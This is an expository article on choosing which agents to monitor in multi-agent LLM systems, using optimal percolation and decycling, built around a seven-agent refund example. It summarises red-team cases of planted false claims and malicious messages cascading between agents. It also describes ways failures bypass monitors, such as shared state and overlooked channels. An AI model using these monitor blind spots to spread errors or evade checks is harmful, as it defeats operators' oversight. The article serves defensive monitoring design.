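# Placing monitors in networks of AI agents with optimal percolation and decycling

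## The problem: too many agents to check, and failures that travel between them

Optimal percolation and decycling are two problems from network science, which studies systems as points joined by lines. Optimal percolation, often called network dismantling, asks for the smallest set of points whose removal breaks a network into small pieces. Decycling asks for the smallest set whose removal leaves no loops. Researchers have mostly used these sets to study whom to vaccinate or which parts of an infrastructure to protect. A newer use would be to choose which AI agents to monitor when an operator runs many that pass work to one another and checking every message costs too much.

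*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) defines an AI agent roughly as an AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, often to reach a goal that someone has set. In most current agents, a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind chatbots, decides what to do next, and ordinary software lets it take actions such as querying a database or issuing a payment. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that interact. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) describe two ways agents can interact, by sending each other messages or by changing something they share, such as a file that another agent reads later.

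In a network of AI agents, one agent's output becomes another agent's input. When the agents are LLMs, the text that the first one writes goes into the second one's context, which is the text a model reads before it writes its own. According to *Agentproof* (2026), many agent frameworks represent the workflow as a diagram of steps and arrows, where work can branch to several steps at once or loop back. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (Custers et al., 2026) presents a system with such a loop. One agent prepares data, another builds a predictive model, and the work can go back for revision if a reviewing agent finds problems.

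### A refund service with seven agents

Suppose an online shop hands its refund requests to seven agents.

| Agent | Job | Sends its output to |
|---|---|---|
| Intake I | Turns the customer's message into a case | P |
| Planner P | Splits the case into questions and assigns them | A, B, C |
| Worker A | Looks up the order and the price paid | R |
| Worker B | Applies the refund policy | R |
| Worker C | Checks the account for signs of fraud | R |
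| Reviewer R | Combines the findings, then approves the refund or asks for another round | P, X |
| Executor X | Pays the customer | no other agent |

X is an executor because its output is an action on the outside world, here a payment.

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. In the refund service, the nodes are the agents. A directed edge points from one node to another. Here, A→R means that A's output becomes R's input, and it does not imply the reverse. The nine directed edges in the table (I→P, P→A, P→B, P→C, A→R, B→R, C→R, R→P and R→X) make up the service's message graph.

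A path follows the arrows from node to node. A simple claim takes the path I→P→A→R→X, with B and C working alongside A. A cycle is a path that returns to its starting node. The service has three cycles, P→A→R→P and the same loop with B or C in place of A. The degree of a node is the number of edges that touch it, so P and R have degree 5, each worker has degree 2, and I and X have degree 1. When direction matters, incoming and outgoing edges are counted separately, so R has three incoming edges and two outgoing edges.

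A connected component is a group of nodes in which every node can be reached from every other by following edges in either direction, and no edge leads out of the group. All seven agents form a single component. Removing R and its five edges leaves two components, one containing only X and the other containing I, P, A, B and C.

Suppose a customer paid $48 for a kettle, but worker A mistakenly reports the price as $480. R receives that figure, along with B's finding that the kettle qualifies for a full refund and C's finding that the account looks normal. The shop requires a second round for any refund above $200, so R sends the case back to P with a summary that includes the wrong price. P draws up new questions about a $480 purchase, but none for A, because the price is already on file. B looks up the rules for expensive goods and reports that they allow the refund. C compares the claim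 with what is normal for refunds of that size and reports nothing odd. R now has three consistent findings and passes the case to X, which pays out $480.

One misread number affected the output of six of the seven agents. The exception is agent I, which has no incoming edges. The extra round, which the shop added as a safeguard, made matters worse because B and C appeared to independently support a price that neither had checked.

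A failure like this, which starts in one agent and corrupts others because they use its output, is a cascade. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, studied cascades in six widely used agent frameworks and found that planting a single false claim could lead to widespread failure. They call the end state "false consensus". They count an agent as corrupted if its output asserts the false claim, or if its conclusion would not hold without it. By that test, B is corrupted as soon as it applies the rules for expensive goods, even if the figure $480 appears nowhere in its report and a search for the wrong number would miss the error.

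The starting fault can be deliberate. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) gives the example of a malicious agent that changes a date from 2016 to 2015, and the wrong year persists through later rounds of discussion. In Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), testers sent one malicious message to one agent on an internal platform with more than 100 agents. The message reached all six agents in the test group, returned to the first, and kept circulating for over twelve minutes, using more than 100 model calls before the agents reached their action limits. Engineers already look for cycles to prevent this kind of damage. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) presents a tool that scans agent code for feedback loops with no effective limit.

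Some groups of agents fail without a failure spreading from one agent to another. Gao (2026), in *EAIR*, describes several service agents that each issue a credit they have permission to issue, but together exceed a cap on compensation. No agent passed a bad message to another, so checking messages would help only if the check also kept a running total of the credits. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues make the broader point that a system of safe agents can be unsafe. The methods from network science address only failures that spread along the network's edges.

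### What a monitor does, and what it costs

A monitor checks every message a chosen agent sends and can block or correct bad ones. It might be a fixed rule, a small classifier, another LLM or a person. A monitor on A would read the report of $480, compare it with the order record, and either block the message or change the price to $48 before it reaches R.

If the monitor catches the error late, it may also have to roll back, discarding the work based on the bad message and rerunning those steps. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, point out that rollback gets much harder once agents share memory, because a message may by then have been forwarded, summarised and stored. In the refund service, rerunning the workflow also cannot recover money that X has already paid out.

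Cost is the main reason not to put a monitor on every agent. *MAS-Shield* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) notes that having a committee of models examine every step of a long exchange often costs more than the task itself. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports token use, where a token is a word or a piece of one, on *AgentsNet* (2025), a set of coordination puzzles for groups of agents. Without an attack, the agents scored 0.82 and used 26,700 tokens on average. Under attack and with no defence, the score fell to 0.44. PeerGuard, which inspects agents in every round, raised it to 0.84 but used 65,800 tokens, about two and a half times as many as the system used without an attack. Auditing only selected outputs gave a score of 0.82 with 54,500 tokens, which is 17 percent fewer than PeerGuard used but still about twice as many as the system used without an attack.

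Checking also takes time, and a false claim can keep spreading while a verdict is pending, as Itkin (2026) observes in *Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief*. A single check at the very end requires less checking, but Wang and colleagues argue in *BRA-Audit* that the auditor then has to read the whole history at once, can miss the source of the error in it, and may have to order a large part of the work redone.

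### The idea borrowed from epidemics

Vaccination programmes face a similar shortage. They can stop an epidemic without vaccinating everyone if vaccinating the right people cuts the routes between the rest. *Network dismantling* (Braunstein, Dall'Asta and colleagues, 2016) treats a vaccinated person as a removed node. If the removals leave only small components, an outbreak in one of them stays there. On a Twitter network of 532,000 nodes, the paper's algorithm needed to remove only 3.4 percent, or about 18,000, to leave no component as large as 1,000 nodes. *Learning Network Dismantling Without Handcrafted Inputs* (2025) shows another social network breaking into small components after losing 7 percent of its nodes.

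Monitoring the right few agents might confine a cascade to a small part of the system, much as vaccination can confine an outbreak. The same reasoning can be used to attack a network. In *Countering Large-Scale Malicious Multiagent Systems by Consensus Breakdown*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues choose which agents to disable so that a hostile group splits into clusters and cannot reach agreement.

The *MAS-Shield* experiments provide a little evidence that position matters among AI agents too. Wang and colleagues ranked agents by how central they were in the graph and audited the top 30 percent. They used six working agents, one of them malicious, on a test of common-sense questions. Averaged over five ways of connecting the agents, accuracy under attack was 67 percent with no defence, 87 percent with audits of randomly chosen agents, and about 90 percent with audits of the central ones, which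 was as good as auditing every agent. Random audits were therefore enough for most of the recovery. Choosing central agents added five points when the agents formed a star around a hub, and almost nothing when every agent talked to every other, since no position in that layout is better than another. Six agents is also a very small network for judging a method meant for large ones.

Ranking agents by centrality is simpler than decycling or dismantling. As of December 2026, no published work appears to use decycling or dismantling to choose which AI agents to monitor. Three papers come closest. In *BRA-Audit*, Wang and colleagues place audits to minimise a score for unchecked output. *Airlock* (2026) uses a minimum-cost cut to contain tainted agents. *AgentsNet* suggests using as monitors a set of agents that touches every link.

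### What the analogy assumes

The move from people to agents brings five assumptions with it, most of them built into the definitions that Braunstein and colleagues use.

1. Links have no direction. Two people who meet can infect each other either way, and a connected component treats all its members as within reach of one another. Messages between agents often run one way. X sends nothing to the other six agents, so a fault in X cannot corrupt them, but an undirected drawing of the refund service makes X look like a possible source of trouble for everyone.

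2. The graph is fixed, and the operator knows it. Someone designed the nine edges of the refund service, so there the assumption is reasonable. On the platform that Microsoft Research tested, each agent chose for itself whom to contact next, and the route did not exist until the message had taken it. Zhou and colleagues deal with change by giving every agent a fresh node for each round of the conversation.

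3. Transmission is certain. The size of a component is a count of everything a failure could reach, which need not be what it does reach. Agents sometimes ignore a false claim or correct it. Xie and colleagues estimated the chance that an error crosses a given link in a given round, and got 0.92 for agents in a layered chain and 0.37 for a decentralised group. Yet in the decentralised group the error still ended up in nearly all the agents, because each had many neighbours and the rounds kept coming. Over a long enough run, then, the assumption may be less far off than the figure for a single link suggests.

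4. Removal is perfect. A removed node neither catches nor passes on anything. Epidemiologists know this to be a simplification: *Message passing for epidemiological interventions on networks with loops* (2025) adopts complete immunity for its own analysis, but its model also allows for a vaccine that only lowers the odds of infection. A monitored agent stays in the system and keeps sending messages, and any bad message the monitor fails to catch goes through as before. Only a perfect monitor, one that misses nothing, matches the removal of a node.

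5. The network is very large. Braunstein and colleagues want the pieces left over to be much bigger than a single node and much smaller than the whole, and with seven agents no size fits that description. Their predictions concern what happens as the number of nodes grows without limit. So does much of the later theory, including the abrupt collapse that *Criticality and universality in network dismantling* (2026) describes, although simulations on real networks gave that result some support. Agent networks are still small by comparison. *Emergent Social Structures in Autonomous AI Agent Networks* (2026) mapped the trust links among 626 agents on a network called the Pilot Protocol, and the largest component had 412 members. An algorithm will run on a graph of that size, or on one of seven nodes, but the theory gives much less assurance there about how good its answer is.

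## What removing the right nodes guarantees

In a large network whose nodes are linked at random, with an average of 3.5 links per node, about 97 percent of the nodes belong to a single connected component. This is called a giant component because its share of the nodes stays the same however large the network grows. A failure that starts inside it and crosses every link it meets will reach about 97 percent of the network. If the mean degree (the average number of links per node) is below 1, a random network has no giant component, and the failure stays within a small component.

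Morone and Makse (2015), in *Influence maximization in complex networks through optimal percolation*, define optimal percolation as the search for the fewest removals that destroy the giant component. Let q be the fraction of nodes removed, and let G(q) be the share of nodes left in the giant component after the best possible choice of removals. The threshold is

q_c = the smallest q between 0 and 1 for which G(q) = 0.

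Below q_c, a giant component survives no matter which nodes go.

For a finite network, someone has to decide what size of piece counts as small. *Criticality and universality in network dismantling* uses the square root of the number of nodes, which is about 32 in a network of 1,000. Mugisha and Zhou (2016), in *Identifying optimal targets of network attack by belief propagation*, allow 1 percent of the nodes, or 10 in the same network. In their review *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*, Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2024) find no agreed value and conclude that it depends on the application. For a network of agents, the threshold depends on how many corrupted agents the operator can tolerate.

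All of this theory treats links as two-way, so the arrows in the refund service play no part in the calculations below.

### The non-backtracking matrix

There is no simple formula for the size of the giant component after a chosen set of nodes is removed. Morone and Makse therefore use a quantity that is easier to calculate, the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how links follow one another.

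They start with two slots for each link, one for each way of crossing it. The refund service has nine links and so eighteen slots, such as A→R and R→A. For the slot i→j, let ν(i→j) equal 1 if node i belongs to the giant component even with node j taken away, and 0 if it does not. To get a 1, node i must still be in the network, and at least one of its other neighbours must belong to the giant component without relying on i. As a formula,

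ν(i→j) = n_i × [1 − ∏ (1 − ν(k→i))],

where n_i is 0 for a removed node and 1 for any other, and the product runs over every neighbour k of i except j. Leaving out j avoids a circular argument, in which i counts as connected because of j and j counts as connected because of i.

Setting every ν to 0 always solves these equations, and that solution describes a network with no giant component. We need to know whether it is stable. If every ν is tiny and positive, ν(i→j) is roughly n_i times the sum of ν(k→i) over i's neighbours k other than j. Updating all the values once therefore means multiplying them by a matrix with one row and one column for each slot.

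The non-backtracking matrix has a 1 wherever one slot leads into another without turning straight back, and a 0 everywhere else. In the refund service, the row for A→R has a 1 under R→B, R→C, R→P and R→X, and a 0 under R→A. Removing a node changes the entry for every path through it to 0.

Over many updates, the values grow or shrink by a steady factor per round, equal to the matrix's largest eigenvalue, λ. If λ is below 1, the tiny values shrink back to 0 and there is no giant component. If λ is above 1, they grow until they settle at a solution with a giant component. So q_c is the smallest fraction of nodes whose removal can bring λ down to 1.

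In a tree, which is a connected network with no cycles, a walker who moves from node to node and never turns straight back always reaches a dead end, so no long walks exist and λ is 0. If the network has one cycle, the walker can go round it forever but never gains a new choice, so the number of possible walks does not grow with their length and λ is 1. If a component has two or more cycles, the walker keeps coming to junctions, so the number of possible walks grows exponentially with their length and λ is above 1.

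The refund service shows all of these cases.

| Agents removed | λ of what remains |
|---|---|
| None | 1.89 |
| I or X | 1.89 |
| One worker | 1.52 |
| Two workers | 1 |
| All three workers | 0 |
| P alone, or R alone | 0 |

I and X are not on any cycle, so removing them changes nothing. One well-placed removal does the work of three poorly placed ones.

In a large random network, λ starts equal to the mean degree. Morone, Min and colleagues (2016), in *Collective Influence Algorithm to find influencers via optimal percolation*, tested the method on a random network with a million nodes and a mean degree of 3.5. As they removed nodes, their estimate of λ fell to 1 just when the giant component disappeared.

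The threshold is higher when failures do not always spread. Morone and Makse show that if a failure crosses each link with probability w, the removals only need to bring λ down to 1/w. If w is one half, for example, λ can stay as high as 2.

The derivation assumes that a node's neighbours are independent once that node is removed. This is nearly true if the network looks like a tree up close, and Morone and Makse accept that their results get worse as short loops become common. Another problem for small networks is that λ depends on loops, not size. Two triangles that share a node have a λ of about 1.44, even in a network of a million nodes where every other node is isolated. The refund service has a λ of 1.89 and only seven agents. For a particular network of agents, it is safer to simulate removing the proposed nodes and count the remaining pieces, which takes a computer very little time.

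### Decycling and dismantling

Braunstein and colleagues study two related problems, decycling and dismantling a network. A decycling set is a set of nodes whose removal leaves no cycles, and the decycling number is the fraction of nodes in the smallest such set. A C-dismantling set is a set of nodes whose removal leaves no connected piece with more than C nodes, and the dismantling number is the fraction of nodes in the smallest such set.

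In the refund service, removing P alone or R alone breaks every cycle, so the smallest decycling set has one agent. The smallest dismantling set depends on C. If C is at least five, removing either P or R is again enough. If C is between one and four, dismantling requires removing both, which isolates the other five agents from one another.

Braunstein and colleagues check whether a set of nodes is a decycling set by removing it and then deleting all leaves (nodes with only one link) and isolated nodes. This may turn other nodes into leaves, so they repeat the deletion until nothing changes. If no nodes remain, the network left after removing the set had no cycles, so the set is a decycling set. Any nodes that remain form the 2-core, in which every node has at least two neighbours.

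The test works because every node on a cycle has two neighbours on that cycle, so none of the cycle's nodes can be the first removed. Conversely, if a 2-core remains, a walk inside it can always leave a node by a different link from the one it entered by. Because the network is finite, the walk must eventually return to a node it has already visited, which completes a cycle.

In the refund service, the stripping removes I and X and then stops, because P and R have four links each and every worker has two. If R is removed first, X is isolated, and I, A, B and C are leaves attached to P. The stripping then deletes these five nodes and P, so R alone is a decycling set.

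In the simulations in *Criticality and universality in network dismantling*, which removed links instead of nodes, the 2-core and the giant component disappeared at the same point, whether the nodes all had similar degrees or a few were very large hubs.

### Why breaking cycles nearly breaks the network

A network without cycles is a forest, which is a set of one or more trees. Removing at most n/(C+1) nodes is enough to break a forest of n nodes into pieces of at most C nodes each. Janson and Thomason (2007) prove this by induction in *Dismantling sparse random graphs*, but there is also a direct argument.

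A tree with n nodes can be split into pieces of at most C nodes by removing at most n/(C+1) nodes. If the tree has more than C nodes, pick any node as the root, and call a node and everything below it that node's branch. Start at the root and keep moving down to a child whose branch has more than C nodes, until no such child exists. Remove the node where this stops. Its children's branches become separate pieces of at most C nodes each. Repeat this on the rest of the tree until at most C nodes are left. Each removal takes a branch of at least C+1 nodes off the tree, so there are at most n/(C+1) removals.

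Janson and Thomason point out that a simple path needs this many removals. Cutting a chain of 1,000 agents into pieces of at most 99 agents takes ten removals, and cutting it into pieces of at most nine takes 100.

Now take any network and remove a smallest decycling set. What remains is a forest, so a further fraction of at most 1/(C+1) cuts it into pieces of size C or less. This gives

dismantling number ≤ decycling number + 1/(C+1).

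As the network and C both grow, the last term goes to zero. So in the limit, the dismantling number is at most the decycling number, for any degree distribution.

For the other direction, start with a smallest C-dismantling set. The pieces left after its removal may still contain cycles, but none of these cycles can be longer than C. Removing one node from each breaks them all. If n_C is the number of cycles of length C or less in the original network of N nodes, then

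decycling number ≤ dismantling number + n_C/N.

Short cycles are rare in a large random network. With a mean degree of 3.5, the expected number of triangles is about seven, whether the network has a thousand nodes or a billion. The number of cycles up to any fixed length also stays bounded, so n_C/N goes to zero and the two numbers are equal in the limit.

A network of 1,000 agents is far from this limit, however. A random network of that size with a mean degree of 3.5 has about 2,000 cycles of length eight or less, so for C = 8 the bound allows about 2,000 extra removals, twice the number of agents. The true gap is much smaller, since one removal can break many cycles at once, but the proof does not give its size.

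Janson and Thomason show that breaking a large random network into pieces of some large but fixed size requires removing almost no more nodes than breaking it into pieces that are each a vanishing share of the whole. An operator with a very large network could therefore choose a much stricter limit C with only slightly more monitors, as long as the limit stays above a handful of agents.

### Where the two problems come apart

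The proof that the dismantling number equals the decycling number requires short cycles to be rare. In a heavy-tailed network, a few hubs have so many links that the average of the squared degree keeps growing with the size of the network. These hubs tend to share neighbours and link to each other, which creates many short cycles. The proof then fails, although the dismantling number is still at most the decycling number.

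Clustering has the same effect. Suppose 1,000 agents work in 100 teams of ten, all members of a team talk to each other, and only the team leads talk to other teams. Monitoring the 100 leads splits the remaining agents into groups of nine. Breaking every cycle takes at least 800 monitors, because any three unmonitored agents in the same team form a triangle. Most of those monitors would break loops within a team that cannot carry a failure out of it.

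On the Twitter network from the previous section, Braunstein and colleagues began with a decycling set and then put nodes back wherever this did not make the pieces too large, which made the set of removed nodes 20 percent smaller. Li, Zhang and Zhou (2021), in *Minimum Long-Loop Feedback Vertex Set and Network Dismantling*, avoid removing some of these unneeded nodes in the first place by treating each tight cluster as a unit and breaking only the loops that run between clusters.

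Deciding whether a network has a decycling or dismantling set of at most a given size is NP-complete, and no known method does it quickly for every large network. Dismantling with C = 1 is the vertex cover problem, a standard NP-complete problem, because isolating every remaining node requires removing at least one end of every link. Braunstein and colleagues extend the proof to larger C by attaching extra leaves to every node, so that any two neighbours left in place form a piece with more than C nodes.

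This describes the worst case, and some networks are easy. The refund service has only 128 possible sets of agents, which someone could check by hand. A network of 50 nodes has about 10^15 possible sets, according to Artime and colleagues.

### How many monitors for 1,000 agents

Braunstein and colleagues predict the smallest decycling fraction for random networks without finding a smallest decycling set. They use the cavity method, a technique from statistical physics that gives accurate estimates but not a rigorous proof here. The table lists their predictions as monitor counts. The last column shows how many monitors the operator would need if they chose agents at random. It uses a formula from Artime and colleagues, in which the giant component disappears once the share of nodes left in place falls to 1/λ.

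| Mean degree | Share in the giant component before any removal | Predicted decycling fraction | Monitors per 1,000 agents | Monitors per 1,000 if chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 58% | 1.25% | 13 | 333 |
| 2.5 | 89% | 9.1% | 91 | 600 |
| 3.5 | 97% | 17.5% | 175 | 714 |
| 5 | 99% | 27.9% | 279 | 800 |

The predictions look sound. On networks of ten million nodes, Braunstein and colleagues' algorithm found decycling sets within about a third of a percentage point of the predicted sizes. For a mean degree of 3, Mugisha and Zhou report a prediction of 13.5 percent from a different calculation, which fits between the second and third rows.

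The number of monitors needed rises quickly with the number of links. At a mean degree of 1.5, about a dozen monitors could contain failures that would otherwise reach more than half the agents. At a mean degree of 5, more than a quarter of the agents need a monitor, which loses much of the saving over monitoring every agent.

The number of removals needed also depends on how evenly the links are spread. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has exactly three links, which makes 1,500 links in total. Removing an agent takes away at most three links, so after s removals at least 1,500 − 3s links remain among 1,000 − s agents. A forest always has fewer links than nodes, so leaving a forest requires at least 251 removals. A random network with the same mean degree needs only about 135, because removing one of its better-connected nodes takes away many links at once. Unlike the predictions in the table,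 251 is an exact lower limit for a finite network, and the same counting gives a lower limit for any list of agents and links.

Breaking a network of 1,000 agents into unmonitored pieces of at most ten can take from 1 to 990 monitors. One is enough if 999 agents talk only to a single coordinator, while 990 are needed if all the agents talk to each other.

### The guarantee, stated exactly

Suppose an operator puts a perfect monitor on every agent in a C-dismantling set, and the message graph includes every route by which one agent can affect another. A failure that starts in a single unmonitored agent can then corrupt at most C unmonitored agents, including the first. If it starts in a monitored agent, it corrupts no others.

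A monitored agent next to the outbreak can still take in a bad message and reach a wrong conclusion, unlike a vaccinated person, who does not catch the disease. The monitor only stops the agent from passing the error on.

The limit of C holds for any failure, however easily it spreads. *Dismantling Efficiency and Network Fractality* (2018) makes the same point about epidemics, where an outbreak can be no larger than the giant component. An operator can therefore rely on the limit without knowing how persuasive a false claim is.

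The guarantee confines an outbreak to one surviving piece but doesn't prevent it, and that piece may be the one that matters most. In the refund service, a monitor on either P or R breaks every cycle and leaves one piece of five agents and one isolated agent, so piece size doesn't distinguish the two placements. Suppose the kettle had cost $18 and worker A reported $180, which is below the shop's limit for a second round. With the monitor on P, the wrong price goes from A to R to X, bypassing the monitor, and X pays it out. With the monitor on R, the approval has to pass a check before X pays.

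The bound applies to each starting point separately, so two failures in different pieces can corrupt up to 2C unmonitored agents. If all the agents run on the same model and share a flaw, a failure can begin in every piece at once, and cutting the links between pieces will not help.

Decycling alone gives no such bound. A chain of 1,000 agents has no cycles, so its decycling number and λ are both zero, but an error by the first agent can still corrupt the other 999. The problem is less severe in random networks. After Braunstein and colleagues decycled a network of 78,125 nodes by removing 17.8 percent of them, the largest remaining tree still held about 2,500 nodes, or 3.2 percent of the original network. Breaking it and the other large trees into pieces of under 1,000 nodes took so few extra removals that the total still rounded to 17.8 percent.

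Placing slightly too few monitors can also leave most of the network connected. Mugisha and Zhou tracked the giant component as they removed nodes from a random network with a mean degree of 3. After they had removed 13.3 percent of the nodes, a single component still held 76 percent of the network. By 13.7 percent, it had collapsed. In a network of 1,000 agents, the first 133 monitors would leave about 760 agents connected, and the last four would separate them. In the same comparison, Morone and Makse's method shrank the component more gradually but had to remove about 16 percent of the nodes to break it up. An operator who can place only half the full set of monitors may do better with a more gradual method.

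### Weak nodes, and why good sets are collective

*Dismantling Efficiency and Network Fractality* explains that nodes that are each important do not necessarily make an important set. An operator therefore cannot rely on ranking agents by importance and monitoring those at the top. Hubs, the obvious candidates, link to each other in many networks, so removing one already breaks many of the loops that removing the next would break.

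Morone and Makse went further and argued that some of the most important nodes have few links. Their method scores a node by multiplying its own onward links by the total onward links of the nodes a few steps away. A node with few links that is surrounded by hubs can therefore outrank a hub. They called such nodes "weak nodes", found many on Twitter, and presented them as a main result.

Braunstein and colleagues tested the claim on a random network of 78,125 nodes with a mean degree of 6. A typical decycling set from their algorithm included about 460 nodes of degree 4 or lower. (The paper gives this as 17 percent of the set, but its other figures imply about 2 percent.) They then reran the algorithm, allowing it to remove only nodes of degree 5 or higher. The low-degree nodes were useful, but higher-degree nodes could replace them with an increase of only about 50 nodes, or 0.2 percent,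 in the size of the set.

The threshold that Morone and Makse calculated is also too high. For a mean degree of 3.5, they estimated that the smallest fraction of nodes that must be removed is 19.3 percent, but Braunstein and colleagues found actual sets of 17.8 percent. In a later survey, *Theories for influencer identification in complex networks* (2018), Pei, Morone and Makse acknowledge that methods based on decycling gave better results than theirs.

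On random networks, the evidence favours Braunstein and colleagues, but Artime and colleagues, whose group includes Makse, still maintain that a node with few links can be crucial if it bridges parts of a network. If two groups of 500 agents are connected only through one agent with one link into each group, removing that agent separates them, while removing a hub with a hundred links inside one group may leave them connected. The bridging agent is not on any cycle, so a method that only breaks cycles would not remove it. Mugisha and Zhou note that their algorithm is unlikely to pick a bridge that contributes little to the network's cycles.

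The more useful finding for an operator may be that there are many good sets. Braunstein and colleagues ran their algorithm 1,000 times on one random network with a mean degree of 3.5, changing only how it broke ties. They got 1,000 different decycling sets, whose sizes differed by at most 40 nodes. Two sets picked at random shared 82 percent of their nodes on average. About 60 percent of the nodes in the network appeared in no set.

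A set built from the nodes that had appeared most often needed 20.1 percent of the nodes to dismantle the network, compared with 17.8 percent for the sets the algorithm found directly. For 1,000 agents, that is 201 monitors instead of 178. If each node contributed a separate amount, the set of most frequent nodes should have been the smaller one. But a node is valuable only in combination with the others in its set, so merging two good sets, or keeping the most frequent nodes from several, can leave a gap that the original sets didn't have.

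Pei, Morone and Makse describe the optimal set as unique, as does *Influencer identification in dynamical complex systems* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2019). The 1,000 near-optimal sets do not strictly refute this, because nobody has shown that any of them is optimal. But the refund service has two smallest decycling sets, P and R. Uniqueness is even harder to defend in a very large network, because q_c is a fraction, and adding one unnecessary node to an optimal set changes the set but not the fraction in the limit.

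Because there are many good sets, an operator could rule out agents that are too expensive to monitor, or that belong to another company, and often still find a set of nearly the same size. The algorithm that Braunstein and colleagues use can exclude these nodes from the start.

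## Recording who passes information to whom

The limit of C corrupted agents holds only if the message graph includes every route by which one agent can affect another. Suppose monitors split 1,000 agents into pieces of at most ten, but the operator overlooked a link between two unmonitored agents in different pieces. The link joins the two pieces, so a single failure can corrupt up to 20 agents. Nine overlooked links could join ten pieces and raise the limit to 100.

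Including a link that doesn't exist is a much smaller mistake. Deleting a link never makes a piece larger, so monitors that work on a graph with an extra link also work without it. The operator wastes some monitors but keeps the guarantee, so it is safer to include a link when it is unclear whether it exists.

### Declared, used and relied-on channels

A channel is any route by which one agent's output can become another's input. The declared graph shows the channels that the configuration allows, and the used graph shows those that carried something in a particular run. The relied-on graph shows only the channels whose content changed what the receiver did.

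The refund service has nine declared channels. When R approves a claim in the first round, the claim uses eight of them, because R never sends the case back to P. If R would have approved the same refund without C's report, the approval did not rely on C→R, so it relied on at most seven channels.

Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, similarly distinguish a workflow's reusable template from the graph of a single run. Li, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, rank channels by the damage an attacker could do through them. They count a channel only if an agent takes in a message from it before the system produces its result, because the declared layout shows only which messages are possible.

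Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, separate what an agent has seen from what influenced it. Older models of how opinions spread assume that people weigh everything they hear, so the two are the same. In the newer model, each source j has a score s_j, which depends on how much the agent has seen from it and how central it is in the network. The source's share of the influence is

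share of j = s_j^(1/β) / (sum of s_k^(1/β) over all sources k),

where β is the width of the agent's attention. Take three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1, their shares are 50, 30 and 20 percent. With β = 0.3, they are about 81, 15 and 4 percent, so one source dominates.

No share falls to zero, so someone has to choose a cutoff below which a channel no longer counts. In their experiments with LLMs, Liu and colleagues showed each agent only the sources that made up the first 90 percent of its influence, which built in some of the narrowing that the model describes.

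Reliance varies from case to case, so the relied-on graph can omit a channel that matters later. R can ignore a hundred routine reports from C and then approve a fraudulent claim because of the next one. The advantage of the relied-on graph is that it is the smallest, and the damage seems to be concentrated in a minority of channels. Li and colleagues found that the top 20 percent of channels accounted for more than half of successful attacks on average.

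Reliance is also hard to measure without rerunning the system with a message blanked out. Li and colleagues tried checking whether the message's information already appeared elsewhere in the receiver's context, but they dropped this shortcut after it failed their validity check. For the guarantee, an operator needs every declared channel plus any other channel that agents could use. The relied-on graph is more useful for deciding which monitors to install first.

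### Reading the declared graph from the code

In LangGraph, a framework for building agent systems, a developer adds each step as a node and joins the steps with edges. The extractor in *Agentproof* reads the finished graph from the software, so nobody has to redraw it.

1. Find the START and END markers, which LangGraph uses for the beginning and end of a run.
2. List the seven agents, and work out what kind of step each one is from its name and the tools attached to it.
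3. Copy the fixed edges, such as I→P.
4. Copy the conditional edges. R can send a case to P or X, so the extractor records both possibilities.

This gives 11 edges. Dropping START→I and X→END leaves the nine in the message graph.

Other frameworks need different extractors. In CrewAI, developers list tasks, and the edges follow from the order of the tasks and any dependencies. In AutoGen, the edges can come from the order in which agents speak, and in Google's ADK they come from how the developer nested one agent inside another. Across 27 tests, the *Agentproof* extractors found every node and edge that the researchers had marked by hand, but the tests used simplified stand-ins for the frameworks. The paper does not measure accuracy on the more varied code that developers write in practice.

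Even a perfect extraction can give the wrong graph for placing monitors. A LangGraph edge determines which step runs next, but not what that step reads. According to *Graph API*, LangChain's documentation for this part of LangGraph, the data sits in a shared state with named slots. With ordinary edges, each step receives this shared state, and a step can write to any slot, including those outside its declared input. If all seven agents in the refund service read and write the full state, there are 7 × 6 = 42 channels, not nine.

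Suppose A writes the price into a slot, and X reads the amount from that slot once R has approved the refund. A monitor on R would have caught the error in the earlier example of the $18 kettle, but here R's message contains only the approval, so the monitor detects no error and X pays out $180. When the route from A to X is recorded, removing R no longer isolates X, and the other six agents stay connected.

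AutoGen, too, can deliver more messages than its graph suggests, although Microsoft's *GraphFlow (Workflows)* describes the edges as the allowed execution paths. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Efficiency Methods for Multi-Agent Systems*, put a filter on each agent that admits only the user's message and messages from senders on an approved list. The software then blocks messages between agents wherever the graph has no edge.

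Zhang and colleagues also record output carried over from the previous round separately from messages sent within a round. Carried-over output is easy to miss. In the $480 case, A did no work in the second round, but its wrong price was still on file.

### Shared memory, files and tools

In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) track four ways influence can pass between agents: messages, shared memory, tools and the execution of tasks. Their graph has a link from one agent to another if influence could pass in at least one of these ways. A tool connects two agents only if one can use it to change something the other later sees, as with a shared ticketing system but not a shared calculator.

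Suppose six agents all read and write the same file. We can represent this by linking every agent to every other agent, which takes 6 × 5 = 30 directed links. If we make the file a node instead, we need 12 links, six for writing and six for reading. For n agents, the first graph has n(n−1) links and the second has 2n.

The choice also changes where an operator can put a monitor. If only agents can have monitors, five of the six need one, because any two unmonitored agents can pass errors to each other through the file. Even then, the sixth agent's bad entries can still reach the others, so blocking every bad entry would take six monitors. If the file is also a node, a single monitor on it can check each entry before any agent reads it.

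Monitoring the shared file reduces the number of monitors but not the amount of checking. If six agents each write ten entries, a monitor on the file checks 60, while monitors on five of the agents check 50. But the operator has only one monitor to install and maintain, and it also covers any agent that starts using the file later. It cannot check messages that agents send each other directly. When an operator counts how many agents a failure could corrupt, the file itself should not count towards C.

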